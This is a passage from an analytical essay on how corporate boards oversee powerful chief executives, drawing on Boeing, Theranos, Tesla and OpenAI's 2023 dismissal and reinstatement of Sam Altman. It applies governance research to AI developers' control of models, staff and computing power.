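Shareholders then sued the directors and officers, and their case against the board resembled the one against Blue Bell's. According to another student summary, StudyBuddy Pro's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, no board committee was specifically assigned to oversee aircraft safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it at meetings. If so, directors would have learned of a safety problem mainly when executives chose to mention it.

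The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) ruled on whether the suit could proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that Vice-Chancellor Morgan Zurn found two allegations sufficient: that the board had set up no way of overseeing safety before the first crash, and that it had ignored warning signs between the first and second crashes. The law firm Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

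In *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors replied that the court had seen only a "partial record" at an early stage and that they were confident the full record would support them. As in the Blue Bell case, the ruling does not establish what the directors did.

If the allegations are accurate, they only partly support the critics of boards. Before the first crash, the directors lacked information, but they did not need to understand flight software to create a safety committee, put safety on the agenda, or ask for a way to hear from engineers directly. After the crash, everyone knew that a new aircraft had come down and that it might be unsafe. If the board still failed to react, more information alone would not have solved the problem.

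The regulator's failure fits the theory better. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had the legal right to refuse approval and far more technical knowledge than a typical director. But it let Boeing employees do some of the certification work, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA kept formal authority over the aircraft, while much of the real authority passed to Boeing.

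Delegation saves a regulator a great deal of work, and the company's engineers usually know the design best, but the regulator then depends on people whose employer wants approval. After an 18-month investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives documented several cases in which these employees, whom the FAA called authorised representatives, did not pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that in one case, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

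The rules also left some information out. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to the relevant fault within four seconds. The committee thought the FAA and airlines should have had information that Boeing withheld. It condemned the company for this but acknowledged that no rule had required Boeing to share the information. An overseer that asks only for what the rules list will miss anything the rule-makers did not foresee.

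The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) summarizes a report in which the committee's majority staff blamed engineers, managers and the regulator. It refers to "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" and "a lack of transparency" by management. A board or regulator needs different remedies for these two faults, because better reporting can reveal what managers hide but can't correct a mistake that the engineers haven't noticed.

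### Eminent directors and technical judgment

Even distinguished directors can't check executives if they can't judge what people tell them. Theranos, an American company that promised to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, had the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger on its board. Its technology did not work as the company claimed, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

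Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos and told him that something was badly wrong with the tests, but Shultz believed Holmes. A director who could have assessed the laboratory's data might have reached a different conclusion. But Holmes also controlled most of the shareholders' votes, so the board would have struggled to remove her even if it had understood the problem. This makes it hard to tell from the case how much expertise would have helped.

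There is little statistical evidence that expert directors improve results. Duchin and colleagues accounted for whether directors had financial expertise, held academic posts, or worked as executives or consultants elsewhere, and Tung reports that this expertise had no significant effect on performance. But these categories are broad enough to include a retired banker and a history professor, neither of whom could tell whether a blood test worked. The result does not show whether a specialist in the company's own technology would help.

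### Whether directors can narrow the gap

Duchin and colleagues largely took as given how hard it is for outsiders to learn about each company. Boards may be able to change this, since directors who find that they know too little can demand better accounts, more forecasts or stricter audits. Armstrong, Core and Guay tested this in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (2014), using the exchanges' 2003 rules.

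Armstrong and colleagues' main measure of information asymmetry comes from share trading records. Dealers buy shares for slightly less than they sell them for, partly to protect themselves against customers who know something they don't. Armstrong and colleagues estimated this part of the price difference, which grows when dealers worry more about such customers.

In data on up to 1,849 companies, a typical rise of 18 percentage points in the share of independent directors reduced this measure by about 6%. More analysts followed the affected companies, which also published earnings forecasts more often. Audit fees rose somewhat at companies that had to make both their board and their audit committee more independent, which may reflect more thorough audits. In some cases the improvement came before the new directors joined. Executives may have shared more information in advance because good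 candidates would not join a board if they expected to be poorly informed.

This is good evidence that the information gap can change. It also counts against a simple reading of Adams and Ferreira's model, since companies on average became more open when their boards became more independent. But the change was small. If dealers had been adding 50 cents to protect themselves, a 6% fall would reduce that to 47 cents. In Duchin and colleagues' draft, fewer than 2% of companies moved between the easy and hard groups from 2000 to 2005. Most companies could therefore have improved modestly while large differences between them persisted.

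Armstrong and colleagues looked separately at companies whose leaders seemed hard to remove, either because insiders owned many shares or because more of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. After these companies' boards gained independent members, their earnings forecasts became less precise and, to some extent, less frequent. The other measures of openness showed no such difference, so there is some evidence, though limited, that powerful executives withhold information from stricter boards.

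Companies whose information was hard to gather and process lagged less than the critics would expect. In an earlier draft of *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012) found that only two of eight measures of openness improved less at these companies.

All of these measures concern information that a company gives the public. Armstrong and colleagues chose them because executives are unlikely to tell directors damaging things in private, whereas auditors, regulators and analysts examine public statements, and false ones can lead to lawsuits. But a company can publish excellent forecasts without disclosing anything about its sensors, and Boeing's directors would have learned little about flight software from a better estimate of next year's earnings.

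Wayne Guay, who co-wrote the paper, makes a similar point in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine. He thinks managers' presentations are a reasonable source of information in most situations. But if something improper is going on, he says, "managers are not going to give you that information." He advises boards to make sure that enough other people, such as auditors, creditors and large investors, are examining the company too. That advice suits financial misconduct, because all these people study accounts. Far fewer outsiders can examine an AI model that the company keeps to itself.

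### When the builders do not fully understand the asset

Aghion and Tirole's argument assumes that managers know more than the board. But even the people who build a large AI model may not know what it will do. They train it on vast amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't fully explain why it produces a particular answer. Directors who ask whether the model is safe may get an honest reply that nobody is sure.

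This partly weakens the case against outside directors, whose disadvantage is smaller when insiders are ignorant too. But it also limits how much Armstrong and colleagues' findings can help, because a company can't disclose what none of its staff know. If the managers in the earlier calculation learned the facts only 30% of the time, nobody would know them in 63% of cases (0.9 × 0.7). In the model, nothing would happen in those cases, because people who know nothing prefer to leave things alone. In practice, a company may go ahead anyway if its rivals are about to release similar products.

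The board can still demand an accurate account of the uncertainty. It can ask which tests the staff ran, which results surprised them, and who disagreed with the decision to release the model. Executives can share or withhold these facts, and Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that a stricter board might well get more of them. The board can also withhold approval until it sees evidence about particular dangers. But passing a set of tests may not show that a model is harmless. If no conclusive evidence exists, the board has to decide how much doubt to accept, and it will probably rely on the judgment of the staff who want to proceed. Boeing's engineers relied on mistaken assumptions, so even a candid report from them would have repeated the error. Someone other than the builders has to test the product to catch that kind of mistake.

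Directors need much less expertise to catch executives deliberately misusing a model than to judge whether the model is safe. An executive who uses a model to find a weakness in a rival's software knows what they asked for, even if no one can explain how the model found the answer. To catch this misuse, a director needs to know who used the model, for what purpose and with whose permission. The board can also define the forbidden uses in advance, so closer monitoring should improve behaviour, as it does with embezzlement. The difficulty is getting records that the executive cannot edit or withhold.

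## The view that control belongs to whoever the organisation cannot do without

A board may have records that no executive can edit and still be afraid to act on them, because the company would collapse without its chief executive. Some people therefore think control belongs to whoever can withhold something the organisation needs, regardless of who is in charge under its charter.

### Ownership and access

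Economists used to explain power inside a company mainly by ownership. No contract covers every situation, so people have to bargain over the rest. Someone who owns a machine needed for production can bargain by threatening to withhold it.

Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argued that access to a critical resource can be a better source of power than ownership. They use "critical resource" to mean anything scarce that the work depends on, including an idea or a person's talent. An engineer who spends years learning the quirks of one company's AI model becomes more useful to that company and harder to replace, without owning any part of the model. Access gives power mainly to people who specialise in this way, whereas ownership can discourage people from specialising.

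A later article by Rajan and Zingales, *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, considers companies whose main resource is people. A company can own a factory and enforce its rights in court, but it cannot own its staff's skills. The article's example is the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Large investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him.

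Saatchi's power came only partly from his own talent. Colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him, which gave him power over their talents and business too. After he left, the shareholders still owned the company, but it had lost a large part of its working organisation.

Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have acted much earlier, and on the organisation's structure rather than pay. The directors could have decided who reported to whom and which executives saw which clients, so that fewer relationships depended on one man. By leaving those decisions to management, they gave away the power they later needed.

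### What boards think a dismissal costs

The Saatchi case doesn't show how many chief executives are indispensable, but one clue is how rarely boards dismiss them. Between 1970 and 2006, boards dismissed about 2% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies each year. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011) points out that the true figure is probably higher, because the count leaves out executives who received six months' notice to retire or time to find another job.

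A low firing rate could mean that most chief executives are good, that replacing them is expensive, or that directors avoid an unpleasant task. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) tried to separate these explanations with a structural model, which describes how a board would decide and is used to estimate the hidden costs that best explain what boards did.

In the model, directors cannot observe a chief executive's ability directly. They start with an estimate and revise it as they see profits and other evidence, such as changes in market share. They then compare the executive with a successor whose ability they don't know. They dismiss the executive if

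expected gain from a successor > real cost to the company + extra cost to the directors.

The real cost of a dismissal includes severance pay, search fees and disruption, all of which reduce profits. Taylor uses the term "entrenchment" for the extra cost that matters to the directors but not to shareholders, such as the stress of the dismissal and the loss of a friend or business ally.

According to *The Cost of Entrenchment* (The Fiscal Times, 2011), Taylor found that boards acted as if dismissing a chief executive cost about $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million was a real cost to the company. Without the other $1 billion, boards in the model would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year. Taylor's own summary gives the total only as "at least $200 million", so the size of the cost is less certain than the conclusion that most of it comes from entrenchment.

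Taylor estimates that removing entrenchment would raise the value of companies by 3% if nothing else changed. But shareholders may have good reason to accept some entrenchment, since a friendly board can help attract a talented chief executive.

These results count against the idea that most chief executives are indispensable. At a typical company in the study, directors seem to have kept weak chief executives mainly because dismissing them was unpleasant, and the company could have managed without them. Taylor found almost no entrenchment among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, perhaps because their directors are better known and care more about their reputations.

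Real replacement costs can still reduce a company's value considerably. In *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, Nickerson (2013) estimated that changing chief executives costs a typical company 20% of its annual earnings. Nickerson also estimated that this cost lowers the typical company's value by 4.8%, largely because it leads companies to keep executives who don't suit them.

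Independent directors can help with entrenchment, because they would not lose a friend by dismissing the executive. They can do much less about the real cost of a dismissal, which the company would bear whoever sat on the board. That cost could be far above Taylor's average if the leader can take most of the staff along.

### How a threat to resign changes the decision

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such a threat. Suppose the directors of an AI developer think there is a 10% chance that their chief executive will misuse its main model and cause $40 billion of harm. The expected harm of keeping the executive is 0.1 × $40 billion, or $4 billion. For simplicity, suppose a successor would cause no harm.

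Dismissal has costs too, and they depend on whether the staff stay.

| Loss from dismissing the leader | If most staff stay | If most staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| Departing staff | $1 billion | $12 billion |
| Investors withdrawing money | $0.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Partners ending contracts | $0.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Total | $2 billion | $20 billion |

If q is the chance that most staff leave, the expected cost of dismissal, in billions of dollars, is

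2 × (1 − q) + 20 × q = 2 + 18q.

With no threat of a walkout, q is close to zero and the directors should dismiss the leader, because the $2 billion cost of dismissal is less than the $4 billion cost of keeping the leader. If most of the staff sign a letter promising to resign, and the directors think there is an even chance that they mean it, the expected cost of dismissal rises to $11 billion. The directors then do better to keep the leader, even though the leader's conduct is as bad as before. Any threat that the directors consider more than about 11% likely to be carried out is enough to change their decision.

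The leader can also get away with worse behaviour. With a 50% chance of a walkout, the expected harm could rise from $4 billion to almost $11 billion before the directors had reason to act.

A threat by staff to resign is more credible if they have somewhere to go together. Few people want to resign alone, but many may be willing to leave if a rival offers to hire them all, as Microsoft did when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023.

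The directors' decision also depends on whose losses they count. If $30 billion of the harm would fall on outsiders, directors who cared only about the company would put the expected harm at $1 billion and keep the leader even without a threat. But if they counted everyone's losses and the possible harm was $400 billion, they should dismiss the leader even if the whole staff were certain to leave. That assumes dismissal would prevent the harm. If the leader and staff did the same thing at a rival, the board would have wrecked its own organisation and prevented little of the harm.

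### Elon Musk and Tesla

Tesla shows how a board behaves when it believes it cannot do without its chief executive. In January 2018 its directors approved a pay award for Elon Musk worth up to $55.8 billion, and a shareholder sued. In *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, McCormick (2024) of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Musk had controlled the decision, although he held only 21.9% of the shares.

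McCormick described Musk as a "superstar CEO", a term from the legal scholars Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel for a leader whom directors, investors and markets believe to be uniquely valuable. Even if the belief is mistaken, it may lead even independent directors to doubt their own judgment and avoid anything that might drive the leader away. Tesla had told investors that it was "highly dependent" on Musk.

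The directors hardly bargained with Musk. He proposed the size of the award and repeatedly changed the timetable, and the chairman of the pay committee testified, "We were not on different sides of things." McCormick found that the board never asked whether Tesla needed the award to keep him. Musk had made clear that he did not intend to leave, and his existing shares stood to gain more than $10 billion for every $50 billion Tesla grew in value.

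Besides dependence, friendship and shared business interests may explain much of the board's behaviour, since Musk, his brother and two directors with close ties to him made up half of it. But Linda Johnson Rice, who had no compromising ties to Musk, also voted for the award.

Tesla's board had resisted Musk before, rejecting several of his demands when Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar energy company he chaired. In an earlier ruling that McCormick discusses, another judge credited the director Robyn Denholm with acting as an effective buffer between Musk and the directors who had conflicts of interest. McCormick warned that "superstar CEO" is an imprecise term that courts should not apply widely.

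McCormick cancelled the award. In June 2024 Tesla sent its shareholders a copy of the ruling and asked them to approve the award again. Most of the votes from shareholders without a personal interest were in favour, but McCormick declined to change her decision.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025 in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. The justices had "varying views" on whether the directors had broken their duties, so they ruled only on the remedy and neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's finding that Musk had controlled the decision on his pay. They restored the award because Musk had worked for six years to meet the targets, and cancelling his pay could not put him back where he started. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* (Bell, Kristy and Grasso) notes that the shareholder who sued won damages of $1.

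By then Musk had suggested that he might pursue other interests where he could have more influence unless Tesla gave him certain assurances, according to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025). In January 2025 the board formed a committee to consider how to keep him. Boardroom Alpha, which analyses company boards, reported that the board gave him an interim award of 96 million shares that August, while the Delaware case was still undecided.

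A much larger award, potentially worth almost $1 trillion, followed in September. Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas, where the law did not require a shareholder vote. But PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award* reproduces Tesla's explanation that Musk would not receive the shares until shareholders approved the award. They approved it in November.

Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), filed in the weeks before the vote, sets out the board's reasons. Denholm, by then its chair, wrote that without a suitable plan "we run the risk that he gives up his executive position", and that Tesla could lose significant value if Musk did so. When asked on television whether the company would be worth half as much without him, Denholm said it was very hard to tell but that he definitely added a premium. These statements were part of a campaign for votes, so Denholm had a reason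 to stress the risk of losing him.

Denholm also said the award was less about pay than about votes. Musk had told investors he was not comfortable building a "robot army" and then being ousted. The committee would have given him the votes without the money if it could, but Denholm said a company can create shares with extra votes only before it goes public.

Musk used the possibility of leaving Tesla to seek lasting protection against removal. The share award gives him a reason to stay, because he cannot collect its economic value for at least seven and a half years. But if he earns the shares, he will also have greater formal authority, and a later board will find it harder to check him even if Tesla no longer needs him.

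### Making a leader easier to replace

The main objection to this view is that boards can reduce their dependence on a leader before a crisis. The usual first step is to plan for a successor. Nestlé's board, for example, had one ready. In *Changing of the Guards*, Cvijanović, Gantchev and Hwang (2018) found that American companies with succession plans faced less uncertainty when they changed leaders and learned faster about a chief executive's ability. Well-run companies may be more likely to have plans, which could explain these results, although the results held after the researchers controlled for differences between companies and industries.

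Investors can also push a company to make its key people replaceable. Rajan (2012) argues in *The Corporation in Finance* that a founder begins by building something unusual with a few people who are hard to replace. Outsiders hesitate to fund this because they could not control the company if those people left. To raise money, the founder has to commit to standardising the company's work until those people, and the founder, can be replaced, and the stock market rewards founders who do this.

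Tesla does not fit this pattern well. It had been listed for fifteen years when its board told shareholders that it could not risk losing Musk. Founders who can raise money on their own reputation have less need to make themselves replaceable. Rajan also thinks that standardising typically makes companies less able to innovate, which the board of an AI developer might not accept.

A named successor is little use unless they can run the asset. The board of an AI developer needs deputies who know how the staff train and operate the model, have the necessary passwords, and deal directly with the main suppliers. It could test this by putting a deputy in charge for a month while the chief executive is away. But the chief executive usually chooses and trains the deputies, and loses bargaining power as they improve. Deputies who owe their careers to the chief executive may also leave when the chief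 executive does. The board would therefore probably have to insist on such arrangements when it appoints the chief executive, before it becomes dependent on that person.

Contracts can also ensure that the company owns the model and the code, and that its agreements with suppliers and investors continue whoever is in charge. The company can pay staff in shares that they forfeit if they leave early, which Rajan and Zingales describe as a kind of glue. This incentive is weakest when the board needs it most, because employees who expect an executive's dismissal to ruin the company will not expect their shares to be worth much.

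Legal rights over ideas are also easy to get around, especially for former employees who know the ideas well. Rajan and Zingales cite the business scholar Amar Bhidé, who found that 71% of the young, fast-growing companies on the Inc 500 list had founders who were exploiting an opportunity from a previous employer.

Imperfect measures can still make a difference. Suppose they cut the loss from a walkout in the earlier example from $20 billion to $8 billion. The expected cost of dismissal becomes 2 + 6q billion dollars, so the directors can dismiss the leader unless they think a walkout is more than one-third likely. Without the measures, an 11% chance was enough to stop them. A 50% chance would still stop them, because the expected cost would be $5 billion against an expected harm of $4 billion.

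### Staff can leave, but the model stays

An AI developer depends on people, but also on computers and on the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. The company can own the weights and ask a court to stop anyone else from using them, so its position is better than Saatchi and Saatchi's. If most of the staff resigned, the board would still have a working model and could sell access to it while hiring replacements.

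How long this would help depends on how quickly the model goes out of date. Rajan and Zingales argued that rapid innovation can protect a company from its own staff, because the technology they leave with may be obsolete by the time they have built a new organisation. But staff who join a rival that already has its own models and computers can start work almost at once, while the model they left behind becomes obsolete.

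An organisation can count on keeping its computers only if it owns them or has a firm contract to use them. Many AI developers rent computing power from larger companies, and a supplier that can cut it off has the same kind of power as an indispensable leader. The supplier may also have its own view of who should be in charge.

A walkout will probably cost less if AI does more of the research and engineering. If models could do three-quarters of the departing staff's work in the earlier example, the loss from the departures would fall from $12 billion to $3 billion, and the total loss from $20 billion to $11 billion. The directors could then dismiss the leader unless they thought a walkout was more than 22% likely. Investors and partners would account for $8 billion of the $11 billion, and the suppliers' share could grow, because AI that does more work needs more computing power. A few employees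 might also become harder to replace if they were the only ones who knew how to direct the models and check their work.

As this happens, control of the weights and computers is likely to matter more than control of the staff. That could strengthen boards, because courts can enforce ownership of a model but cannot make people stay. But Rajan and Zingales' work on access suggests that ownership is not enough to give a board control if only the chief executive's closest colleagues can log in to the model.

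Executives would need their staff less too. Today, a chief executive who wants to misuse a model probably needs help from engineers, who can refuse or tell the board. If the model can do the engineers' work, the executive may need no one's help. To benefit from the change, a board would have to control access itself, for example by requiring two people, one of whom answers only to the directors, to approve any use of the weights outside normal service. It would also need its computing supplier to agree in advance to follow the board's instructions if the board and the chief executive disagree.

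## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's directors had made few such preparations when they dismissed Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Much of the evidence about the crisis comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning their charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Few of the main witnesses were neutral. Musk owns a competing AI developer and wanted the court to remove Altman. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had both complained about Altman, have since founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever also had good reason not to damage OpenAI, because he valued his stake in it at about $7 billion,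 according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

### A board with unusual freedom

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, to pay for its research, it created a company whose investors could earn profits up to a limit. The nonprofit's board controlled that company under an arrangement that OpenAI revised in 2025. The nonprofit had no shareholders and its directors chose the board's members, so investors could not vote directors out. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and supplied computing power, but had no board seat.

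The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, and that the board may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. OpenAI's directors could therefore dismiss Altman without showing that he had cost anyone money.

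The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, chief scientist Sutskever and president Greg Brockman worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority of six is four, so the three outsiders could not dismiss Altman without a vote from Sutskever or Brockman.

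Sutskever gave them that vote. In a sworn pretrial deposition in October 2025, he said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession for different reasons. The board had the same legal powers throughout but could not use them against Altman until those directors had left.

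### What directors say they were not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," former board member Toner said in an interview covered by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She testified similarly before a jury, adding that she was used to the board not hearing about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

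Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, remembered the launch similarly. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But she considered Altman a friend, and as a director she had voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal that Musk was attacking in court. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people foresaw its popularity, so the company's managers may not have thought the launch was a matter for the board.

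That excuse is weaker for an incident in India. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described it in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach". Microsoft had let users in India try an early version of ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it.

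Farrow and Marantz also report that Altman had privately agreed to resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary, and that the other directors learned of this late. Brockman described the agreement as an informal promise that Altman had insisted on making. Altman disputes that he made it in exchange for the job.

McCauley told the court that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also described resistance to oversight, "repeated crisis events" and complaints from senior managers.

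Altman denied the central charge and rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified. He attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings", criticised how the directors had handled his removal, and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations.

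There is also evidence that Altman told the board about some sensitive matters. When OpenAI considered a large deal with Helion, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interests in it and did not vote. Zilis nonetheless thought the deal came "super out of left field", according to Wang. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers questioned Altman at the trial about Helion and other companies in which he held stakes.

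The testimony does not settle whether Altman misled the directors or simply failed to tell them things. The difference matters a great deal in deciding whether he deserved to lose his job, but less in judging how well the board could oversee him, because either way directors were learning about important events from social media and a chance conversation.

### Sutskever's memo

The outside directors got most of their evidence from Sutskever. He had been discussing Altman with them, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had supporting screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

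Sutskever sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman. Sutskever testified that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, supplied most or all of the screenshots. Sutskever also relied on her for events he had not seen. She told him one claim, about why Altman had left an earlier job, that she had heard from another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check it with that executive. He also did not speak to several other people named in the memo because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to some of them, but he did not know whether anyone had.

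Murati's testimony under oath supports part of what he wrote. She said that Altman was at times deceptive, and that her concern was about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She also said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

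The memo also covered that episode, which shows the risk of relying on one source. Sutskever had believed he knew whether Altman wanted the model to go through the review, but later realised he had only heard about it second-hand. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Neither he nor, as far as he knew, any other director had done the work needed to defend the account, though he had not found it to be false.

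Dario Amodei, who was outside this group, had come to a similar conclusion. He left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, and had written in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". This makes the pattern more believable, although Amodei now competes with Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in them, but describe many smaller alleged deceptions, such as offering two people the same job, that a reader could dismiss one at a time.

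### From the dismissal to the staff letter

On Friday 17 November, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to go to a Formula One race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. Altman asked how he could help. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 about Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, recounts the exchange.

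The board said in a public statement that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. The statement gave no examples. The board named Murati interim chief executive and expressed "the utmost confidence" in her. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company that afternoon. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) soon reported three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

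Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he later called "a sort of government-in-exile". He recalls telling people there to relax, but says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them about an "evil coup". When the board pressed Altman on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, he answered, "I can't change my personality," people on the call told The New Yorker.

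Over the weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever did not know which side had raised the idea. He opposed it but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. If his account is right, the board dismissed Altman before settling how OpenAI would carry on without him.

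OpenAI's remaining executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. A nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity could in principle do more good by closing than by carrying on badly. But Toner's reply signaled to the staff that the board might accept the loss of their jobs and everything they had built.

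Within two days of the dismissal, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new Microsoft subsidiary.

On Monday most of the staff signed a letter to the board. They wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". According to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they demanded that all current directors resign and that the board appoint two new lead independent directors. They said they might otherwise join the Microsoft subsidiary, and that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone.

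By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine. But nobody has seriously disputed that the great majority of the staff wanted Altman back.

According to Hao, Murati was the first to sign. She had complained about Altman's conduct, but she testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever also signed, and later told the court he did so to try to save the company from destruction.

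The investors Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global Management were also trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Thrive was due to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so many of the people signing the letter stood to lose a large sum within weeks if he stayed away.

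Microsoft's part in Altman's return remains in dispute. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he asked the board for clarity and made contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff, but did not demand Altman's reinstatement. One of Musk's lawyers called Nadella "instrumental" in the reinstatement and in choosing the new directors. Nadella may well have demanded nothing, since the job offer alone made the staff's threat to leave much more credible.

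### The terms of Altman's return

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held out against reinstating Altman through Monday. They were three of the board's four remaining members, so they had enough votes to keep him out even after Sutskever changed sides. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board. The old directors won some concessions, since Altman did not get his board seat back at first and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

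In his message to staff, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. He also named more than a dozen managers and said they were "clearly ready to run the company without me". If he was right about them, OpenAI already had the capable deputies that a succession plan is meant to produce, but it could not use them because they did not want the job on those terms.

### The WilmerHale review

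Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or partners. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had not expected to destabilise the company.

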